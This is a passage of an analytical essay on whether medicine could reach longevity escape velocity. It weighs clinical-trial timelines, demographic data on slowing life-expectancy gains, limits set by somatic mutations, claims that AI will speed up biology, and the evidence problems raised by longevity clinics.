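A drug that only slows aging would add years gradually. If it slowed aging by 20%, it would take a century to add 20 years. It would still make the other therapies easier to use successfully, because people would age only 16 years between treatments 20 years apart.

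### Overlapping programs

The calculation so far assumes that researchers finish one therapy before starting the next, but they do not have to. Engineers distinguish latency, the time one job takes from start to finish, from throughput, the number of jobs finished per year. A distillery that ages its whisky for 12 years can still sell a new batch every year, because it fills new barrels every year.

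In the same way, if five companies began 19-year programs about four years apart, a new therapy would arrive roughly every four years, and each would need to make people only four years younger. This seriously weakens any use of Kelly's argument to rule out escape velocity, because slow trials delay each therapy but don't by themselves limit how many arrive per decade.

Overlapping programs don't help when the designers of one therapy need the long-term results of another. If a second-generation reprogramming therapy had to avoid cancers that the first generation caused after 15 years, nobody could start work on it until those cancers appeared.

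De Grey's theory makes this problem worse. In his 2006 talk he said that some parts of aging are additive, so that solving one gives more time to solve others, but that people are "only as strong as our weakest link". If seven repair therapies arrived three years apart and each kind of damage could kill on its own, most of the benefit would come with the seventh. Researchers would then have to test the combination, and those tests could not start until all seven were available.

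Some problems may also appear only at ages that nobody has yet reached. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Will we ever achieve immortality?* that nobody has lived past 120 since Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122. Doctors treating the first people to reach 125 would have no older patients to learn from. If a new disease appeared at that age and took 19 years to cure, many of those patients would die of it, but people 20 years younger would get the cure in time.

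De Grey expects researchers to anticipate such diseases. He also argues that the required rate of progress falls over time, because the more kinds of damage doctors can repair, the longer the rest takes to become dangerous. That is reasonable if the remaining damage builds up slowly. But if the remaining damage is the hardest to repair, actual progress might slow as much as the required rate falls.

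The time needed for testing and review also limits how soon the first therapy can arrive, however many are in development. Phase 3 and regulatory review together take an average of 4.6 years for recent drugs. At that pace, a drug would have to enter phase 3 by about the middle of 2027 to help people reach escape velocity in 2032. Partial reprogramming is still in phase 1 trials in the eye, and results from VITAL-H, the trial that includes rapamycin, are expected around 2031. For Kurzweil to be right, several treatments would have to work far better than anyone has shown, or skip most of the usual testing. He expects simulated trials to replace much of that testing.

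Kurzweil's plan also depends on robots small enough to travel in the blood, which he expects to destroy germs and take over some of the work of organs in the 2030s. He expects drugs in the 2020s to keep people alive until then. By the end of the 2030s, he says, people will largely be able to overcome disease and aging. Even on a 12-year schedule, developers would have to start in 2027 to have the robots ready by 2039.

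De Grey's forecast allows more time. A 12-year program that started between 2026 and 2029 would finish within his latest window, but a 19-year program would have had to start between 2019 and 2022. His view is also closer to Kelly's than one might expect. According to the notes to the McCormack interview, he explains why AI cannot replace the missing biological experiments. In 2006 he named "the tedious things, the hardware" as the limit on accelerating progress.

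People now in their thirties or forties could benefit even if Kurzweil and de Grey are far too optimistic. Steele points out that they can expect to live about 40 more years on average, long enough for two consecutive 19-year programs. But according to Fight Aging!, a website that strongly supports this research, a few more decades could pass at the present pace without good data on how early therapies affect human lifespan.

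### Slowing gains in life expectancy

In a 2024 paper, Jay Olshansky and three colleagues called radical life extension "implausible" in this century. They defined it as life expectancy rising by 0.3 years per year, less than a third of escape velocity. They studied the eight countries with the longest-lived people, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy there rose by an average of only 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, according to Ynetnews' *Increase in human life expectancy slowing significantly, study finds*.

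They also estimated that 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born recently in these places will live to 100. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* gives the highest figures as 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys in Hong Kong.

Their explanation is largely arithmetic. Saving a baby adds about 80 years of life, while saving an 85-year-old adds perhaps six. Rich countries have already saved nearly all the babies, so further gains must come from extending the lives of old people. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, a lifespan.io article, reports their estimate that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in mortality, close to the 8.3% that the Gompertz law gives. They estimate that raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut, a figure the Gompertz law doesn't explain.

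Forecasts for people already alive also show slower gains in life expectancy. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* reports that life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year between the 1900 and 1938 generations. For those born from 1939 to 2000, it forecasts a gain of about 0.2 years per birth year, or only 0.32 if future improvements in mortality are twice as large as expected.

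Olshansky's forecasting record is fairly good. In 1990 he argued that life expectancy was approaching a ceiling of around 85 (UIC Today, *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*). More than three decades later, life expectancy for men and women combined is about 84 in Japan and 85 in Hong Kong. The demographers James Oeppen and James Vaupel disagreed with him in 2002, noting that women's life expectancy in the leading country had risen by three months a year for 160 years.

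The slowdown varies by region. Bonnet and colleagues found that life expectancy in the leading European regions kept rising by about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. Most of the overall slowdown came from regions that were already behind, especially from deaths between ages 55 and 74. The researchers also note that many people in the 1960s thought progress had ended, shortly before better treatment and prevention of heart disease restarted it.

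De Grey accepts Olshansky's data but not the conclusion. He told lifespan.io that the paper gives solid evidence that large gains require breakthroughs against aging, but no reason to call such breakthroughs implausible. This is a good reply, because past mortality is weak evidence about a kind of medicine that nobody has used. Olshansky and his colleagues themselves write that their limits "are not brick walls".

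The data are harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's argument that medical progress is exponential and that the past twenty years are a misleading guide. If progress had been exponential in its effect on survival, *r* should have grown. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, it stayed about the same at ages 75 to 84 and fell at ages 55 to 74, so three decades of rapidly improving computers didn't produce an acceleration. The figures end in 2019, before AI had much effect on medicine, and can't rule out an acceleration now.

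Steven Austad, the biologist who helped propose the mouse indicators of slow aging, has bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 was already alive in 2000. Both agree that Austad can win only if there is a breakthrough, probably by about 2050.

### Mutations in cells that are never replaced

A newer objection is that some damage may be impossible to repair. Cells accumulate mutations throughout life, and occasionally one disables a gene the cell needs to survive. In *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*, Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026) calculated how long people would live if medicine removed every cause of aging except these mutations.

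They first imagined people who kept the mortality of a 30-year-old in Switzerland. Half would still be alive at about 1,760, with accidents and other misfortunes killing the rest. The team then added mutations. A neuron in the outer brain gains about 24 a year, and roughly one in 10,000 is lethal, so about 0.24% of the remaining neurons die each year. After *t* years the surviving fraction is

e^(−0.0024*t*).

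In the model, the brain typically fails after 198 years, when about 38% of its neurons have died. The heart fails after 212 years because almost none of its muscle cells are replaced either. The liver, which grows new cells, lasts for tens of thousands of years. Combining the organs, the team estimated a median lifespan of 156 years, or between 146 and 194 depending on how closely the organs' failures are linked. They note that this is well short of what people hope escape velocity will achieve.

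The lifespan in the model would still be about twice the present median, so the model is a much stronger objection to living to 1,000 than to living to 150. The figures are also very uncertain, because the time until an organ fails is inversely proportional to the chance that a mutation is lethal, and that chance is extremely hard to measure. The team's estimate is near the top of the plausible range. If the true chance were a fifth of that estimate, the brain would last about 1,000 years.

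Mikhail Blagosklonny rejected the idea of a fixed limit. In *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (2021), he pointed out that drugs, diets and genetic changes extend maximum lifespan in animals, and argued that centenarians die sooner than they need to because doctors treat them less thoroughly. With better care, someone might well break Calment's record. But Efimov and colleagues calculate that at a 110-year-old's mortality rate, half of people die within a year, so good care alone would not get many of them to 130.

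The most important reply to the mutation model is that Efimov and colleagues assume nobody replaces lost cells or reduces the rate of mutation. Replacing lost cells is one of the seven repairs that de Grey has proposed for two decades. Efimov and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that replacing neurons may be the only way to live past 150.

Steele mentions late-stage trials in which surgeons are already implanting laboratory-grown brain cells in people with Parkinson's disease to make up for lost neurons that produce dopamine. Replacing neurons that store a person's memories would be much harder. The new cells might gradually learn from the old ones around them, or the patient might slowly forget who they were. Researchers would probably have to follow patients for decades to find out which.

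## How much time the shortcuts could save together

The shortcuts overlap, so together they save less time than the sum of their separate savings. For example, faster recruitment saves no time on a trial that a simulation has replaced. The table shows how long an imaginary drug that slows aging by 20% might take to get from a promising compound to evidence that it lengthens healthy life. Each column includes the savings from the columns to its left, and each step begins when the one above it ends. All the figures are illustrative assumptions, in years.

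| Step | Present practice | No administrative delay | Validated surrogate as well | Trusted simulation as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan study in mice | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Animal safety tests | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Phases 1 and 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Setting up and filling the main trial | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Follow-up in the main trial | 10 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Analysis and review | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
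| Illustrative total | 24 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Longest wait | For deaths | For deaths | For health scores to diverge | For a check in real people |

The present-practice column assumes average lengths for phases 1 and 2 and a ten-year survival trial of about 14,000 people aged 70. Fight Aging!'s *Nobody is Counting on the Near Term Emergence of a Regulatory Path* quotes an estimate by James Peyer, head of the longevity company Cambrian Bio, that a longevity trial takes six years and costs $150 million. That is plausible for a trial like TAME, and a six-year trial would cut the total to 20 years. But few companies want to start with such a trial. They usually seek approval for one fast-moving disease first and leave the larger prevention trials until later, which makes commercial sense but delays proof that a treatment extends life.

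Removing administrative delay saves nine years, the largest saving in the table. It requires no scientific discovery, but hospitals, ethics committees and regulators would have to be ready whenever the investigators are. The speed of the RECOVERY trial suggests that investigators could recruit everyone for a large trial in half a year, at least in an emergency. Even then, they would spend ten of the remaining 15 years waiting for participants to die.

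With a validated surrogate, investigators could measure a health score for three years instead of tracking survival. The eight-year total excludes the time needed to validate the score. If validation took 15 years, the score would be ready no sooner than the result of a survival trial run without administrative delay, so it would save time only for later compounds.

The two-year total assumes that a simulator can replace the animal studies and most of the early human trials, leaving a one-year trial to check its predictions. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi sensibly propose that regulators say what uncertainty each required study is meant to resolve, and accept a model instead if it can resolve it. They argue that laboratory analysis may be enough for a near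 copy of an existing drug, but that no model can replace a real trial for a new kind of Alzheimer's drug. The first drug to slow human aging would clearly need a real trial too.

Developers could work up to such a simulator in stages. Chinen's *How many countries of geniuses will it take to end death?* (2026) suggests that a model able to predict what a new drug does to the molecules in a living cell might soon lead to a simulated roundworm. Biologists could check simulated worms' lifespans against those of real worms in about six weeks. A simulated person would take much longer to check. After the two years in the table, hardly anyone would have taken the drug for more than a year, so its late harms would still be predicted rather than observed.

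These totals are for one round of development. Three successive rounds would take 72, 45, 24 and 6 years. If discovering each compound adds three years, a round would take 27 years under present practice and 18 without administrative delay. So better administration alone could bring the wait under the 20 years that de Grey thinks a first generation of therapies would provide.

### Amodei's compressed century

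In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known case that AI could speed all this up. He supposes that millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that in five to ten years they could make as much progress in biology as people alone would make in 50 to 100 years.

Like Kelly, Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days, because cells and animals "run at a fixed speed" and many experiments must be done in sequence. He also makes Kelly's point about physicists who lack data from a bigger particle collider. He is "very skeptical" that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year.

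They differ mainly over how many slow experiments progress requires. Amodei thinks roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. He expects AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few scientists tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments. Some also come much later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defense system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Because many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could work on them in parallel.

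This is decent evidence that smarter scientists would invent tools faster. It is weaker evidence that they would develop treatments for aging faster, because a biologist can find out within days whether a gene editor has cut the right gene, but finding out whether a treatment slows aging takes much longer.

Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows clinical trials, but he attributes much of the delay to drugs that "barely work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so investigators need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking. Schoenfeld's formula supports his argument, because a trial needs far fewer deaths to detect a stronger effect. Amodei thinks a drug that worked very well could get through trials in about a year, and that a few attempts at each problem would be enough.

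How long a trial of an aging drug must run depends on how the drug works. Suppose a treatment immediately made 70-year-olds biologically 20 years younger. In a one-year trial of 2,000 people, about 20 of the control group would die, compared with three or four of the treated group, and the benefit would be clear. A drug that completely stopped aging but reversed none of it would be much harder to test. Both groups would start with the same risk of death, so even a trial of 10,000 people would need about four years to detect the difference. Stronger drugs can shorten both kinds of trial, but they can shorten a trial of rejuvenation far more.

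AI also shows little sign yet of producing stronger drugs. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have failed in phase 2 about as often as others. Only a few have reached phase 2, and none was designed with anything like the AI Amodei describes, so this is weak evidence against his view.

### Doubling the human lifespan

Amodei's boldest guess is that the human lifespan could double to 150. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, so he calls another doubling "on trend". He acknowledges that those gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and that slowing aging would require different treatments.

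That difference undermines the argument from the trend. Under the Gompertz law, adding 75 years to life expectancy by lowering death rates would mean dividing the rate at every age by more than 600. Slowing aging to half its normal speed from birth would have roughly the same effect. Amodei points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, but the best single drug in the Interventions Testing Program lengthened the median lifespan of mice by 26% at most. He also mentions turtles that live for 200 years, but they don't show that a drug could make a person live that long.

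In a footnote, he concedes that medicine might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without anyone knowing it. He thinks the greatest need may be for reliable biomarkers of aging that a drug couldn't improve without also improving the patient. His forecast for aging therefore relies on a validated surrogate, which is unlikely to be ready in that time.

### Limits outside the AI

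The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: better AI methods, the products people build with them, and the use people make of those products.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two systems that learn from experience. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but took more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads can kill people and developers had to expand their tests cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor put drug testing among the experiments that face "hard limits" because of the harm they can do. They think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers quickly scale up experiments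 on people.

The comparison with cars suits anti-aging drugs, which healthy people would take for decades. Electrification, another of their examples, fits less well. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work, whereas a patient only has to take a pill. Amodei rightly notes that medicines usually spread well once they exist. Society can also loosen its limits on experiments, as it did for the COVID-19 vaccines, when everyone could see that delay was doing harm.

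Some of the essay's evidence about how little AI contributed to real work has quickly become outdated, but the argument about experiments doesn't depend on that evidence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, applies the thesis even to AI systems that improve themselves, because many of the limits lie outside those systems. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan again list regulation among the things that come between a new capability and its economic effects. They add that such a list can help people find the bottlenecks that hold back useful applications.

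A survey published in 2026 suggests that testing is already a bottleneck. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT questioned 637 American and British researchers, who said AI saved them about seven hours a week. Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. A backlog isn't necessarily bad, because scientists will waste fewer experiments if AI can pick out the best ideas, but they will still have to run the experiments that test those ideas.

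### Better drugs, slow trials

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better AI-designed drugs might need trials of only about a year. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her main example is osteoporosis.

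Researchers can predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, because rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause. About 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet those trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Fractures are rare, even among people at high risk, so investigators have to wait for enough of them to occur. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

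Teslo's example doesn't entirely refute Amodei, because Amodei is talking about how much drugs help as well as how often they succeed. A drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need a much smaller trial. But osteoporosis shows that trials can remain long and expensive even when predictions are good, and healthy people die even less often than people with osteoporosis break bones.

Long trials may also mean fewer drugs to test. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in 2015 that blood cancers, for which the FDA usually accepts quick surrogates, attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumors. They estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Patents keep running during trials, so a ten-year survival trial would use up half of the usual 20-year term.

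Even a good surrogate can take years to be accepted. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density through the FDA's process as a surrogate for fractures. Teslo blames the delay more on scattered data, poor funding and an opaque procedure than on scientific difficulty. She also recommends Australia's system for early trials, in which an ethics committee approves most studies and the investigators need only notify the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time American sites take.

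*Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) adds the case of KJ, a baby whom doctors treated with a gene-editing therapy made only for him. His doctors know how to do the same for other children, but high manufacturing costs, partly due to regulation, make that difficult.

Amodei has recently put more weight on regulation. He told Patel that AI would produce so many drugs that the approval process would get "jammed up". In an essay from June 2026, he says drugs typically take seven or eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory system. He wants regulators to decide now what they would require before accepting AI predictions of toxicity, simulated control groups and new surrogate endpoints, which he calls "particularly important in aging". He and Teslo now agree on much of the remedy, although Amodei still expects stronger drugs to speed up some trials without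 reform.

Some people who run large drug companies are less optimistic. Fiona Marshall, who leads biomedical research at Novartis, thinks AI could eventually save five years of discovery but can't bypass human safety trials, Fortune (2026) reported. Her boss, Vas Narasimhan, who is also on Anthropic's board, thinks AI will not cure cancer within a decade because people understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body, the Israeli news site ynet reported in November 2026. The 5% is an impression rather than a measurement, much like Kelly's "tons" of missing data, but Narasimhan has plenty of experience with drugs that ought to have worked, including Novartis's pelacarsen.

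### Treatment before proof

The quickest way to get an anti-aging treatment is to take it without waiting for proof. This is often legal in the United States, where doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes. The FDA approved rapamycin in 1999 to stop patients from rejecting transplanted kidneys, and some doctors now prescribe it to healthy people who hope to live longer.

Researchers have learned very little from them. Fight Aging! notes that researchers can find a few hundred users to question but have no good data on how long those users live. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson took rapamycin for almost five years before stopping in 2024. He reported skin infections, higher blood sugar and a faster resting heart rate. He was also following many other anti-aging regimens, so nobody can tell how much of this the drug caused or whether it helped him.

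Montana has made it easier to sell unapproved drugs. Under a law passed in 2025, clinics can get a license to offer treatments that have completed only phase 1 trials, and their customers don't have to be ill. A 2018 federal law had already given patients with life-threatening diseases similar access. The Montana clinics must obtain informed consent and spend 2% of their yearly profits on helping the state's residents get treatment. However, drug companies don't have to supply them, and federal restrictions on unapproved drugs still apply, so it is uncertain how much the clinics will be able to sell.

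Other clinics operate in special jurisdictions abroad. Próspera, a privately run economic zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets businesses choose or propose many of their own regulations. The company Minicircle has sold a gene therapy there for about $25,000. The therapy is supposed to make the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. In 2024 the Honduran supreme court ruled such zones unconstitutional. Próspera carried on operating, but a clinic there that promised to follow its patients for 15 years might have to close before then.

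A customer who could buy a drug straight after phase 1 would wait about six years instead of 24, based on the present-practice figures. But even if 30 volunteers had taken it without a serious reaction, the risk of one could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. Selling the drug would also make it harder to recruit for a trial, as happened with Makena.

Selling longevity treatments to customers also doesn't provide a fair comparison for testing whether they work. Friend (2025) reports in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* that the world had fewer than 100 longevity clinics in 2013 and more than 3,000 a decade later. Membership of one American chain, Fountain Life, costs $21,500 a year. The richest Americans already live about 12 years longer than the poorest, which by the Gompertz law means that the poorest die at nearly three times the rate of the richest. A clinic's rich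 customers could therefore outlive other people even if its treatments did nothing.

### Keeping the comparison

States could recover some of the lost evidence with a registry, by requiring every licensed clinic to record what it gave each customer and linking those records to later cancers and deaths. This would work best for detecting harms that are otherwise very rare, such as the cancer caused by DES. It would work badly for detecting a 20% reduction in mortality, because the customers' mortality would probably differ from everyone else's by more than that even without treatment.

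Random assignment would solve this problem. When British researchers tested streptomycin against tuberculosis in 1947, they didn't have enough of the drug for everyone, so choosing who got it at random was arguably the fairest method anyway. Within six months, four of the 55 patients given streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 in the control group.

A clinic with a limited supply could do the same by using a lottery to decide who starts now and who starts in three years. For a drug that immediately cut mortality by 20%, about 10,500 people aged 70 would be enough to show the benefit before the second group started. The method would be much less useful for a drug that slowed aging by 20%. After three years the early group would be only 0.6 years younger biologically, and even if that gap lasted for life, confirming it would take more than 11,000 deaths.

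Trials of slow-acting drugs therefore need to run longer or enroll far more people. The clinics might have enough people. If each of 3,000 clinics enrolled 50 people aged 70, they would have 150,000 participants, slightly more than a five-year trial of this drug requires. The clinics would all have to test the same drug and give half of the participants a placebo, which would be difficult for businesses that sell treatments.

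AgelessRx, a company that sells rapamycin online, showed that a small version is possible when it helped run PEARL, a trial that gave people rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. In 2025 the investigators reported no significant effect on deep abdominal fat, the main outcome, although women on the higher dose gained some muscle. Only 114 people completed the trial, far too few to learn anything about survival.

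### Why age changes the gamble

Suppose experts give an untested treatment a 20% chance of adding ten healthy years, a 10% chance of killing the patient soon afterward and a 70% chance of doing nothing. Suppose also that a trial would take 15 years to show which effect the treatment has. An 85-year-old can expect to live about six more years, and a 40-year-old about 40.

| Average effect on remaining life, in years | 85-year-old | 40-year-old |
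|---|---|---|
| Possible benefit | 20% × 10 = 2 | 20% × 10 = 2 |
| Possible harm | 10% × 6 = 0.6 | 10% × 40 = 4 |
| Take it now | 1.4 gained | 2 lost |
| Wait for the trial | 0.1 gained | 1.9 gained |

The 85-year-old has less to lose and only about a one-in-20 chance of living to see the results. The 40-year-old will very probably still be alive, so can wait and take the treatment only if it works. A reader of Fight Aging! reached the same conclusion, commenting that someone over 60 might try every early therapy but that younger people should wait for the science.

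The answer depends on the treatment's 20% chance of working, which is an invented figure. With the other figures unchanged, the treatment is worth the risk for the 85-year-old only if that chance is above 6%, and for the 40-year-old only if it is above 40%. Even in mice, only about 15% of the Interventions Testing Program's treatments work at the first dose tried. The share that would add ten years to a human life must be much smaller, so the 85-year-old should probably refuse most of what longevity clinics sell. A frail patient may also be more likely to die of the treatment and less likely to gain ten years from it.

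When the treatment is worth the risk, the 85-year-old has a reason to avoid the trial, even though everyone else needs its results. Accepting an equal chance of getting the treatment or a placebo would lower their life expectancy by 0.7 years, and most of the benefit of the results would go to younger people. Clinics could partly compensate participants by charging $25,000 to customers who insist on the treatment and nothing to those who accept random assignment.
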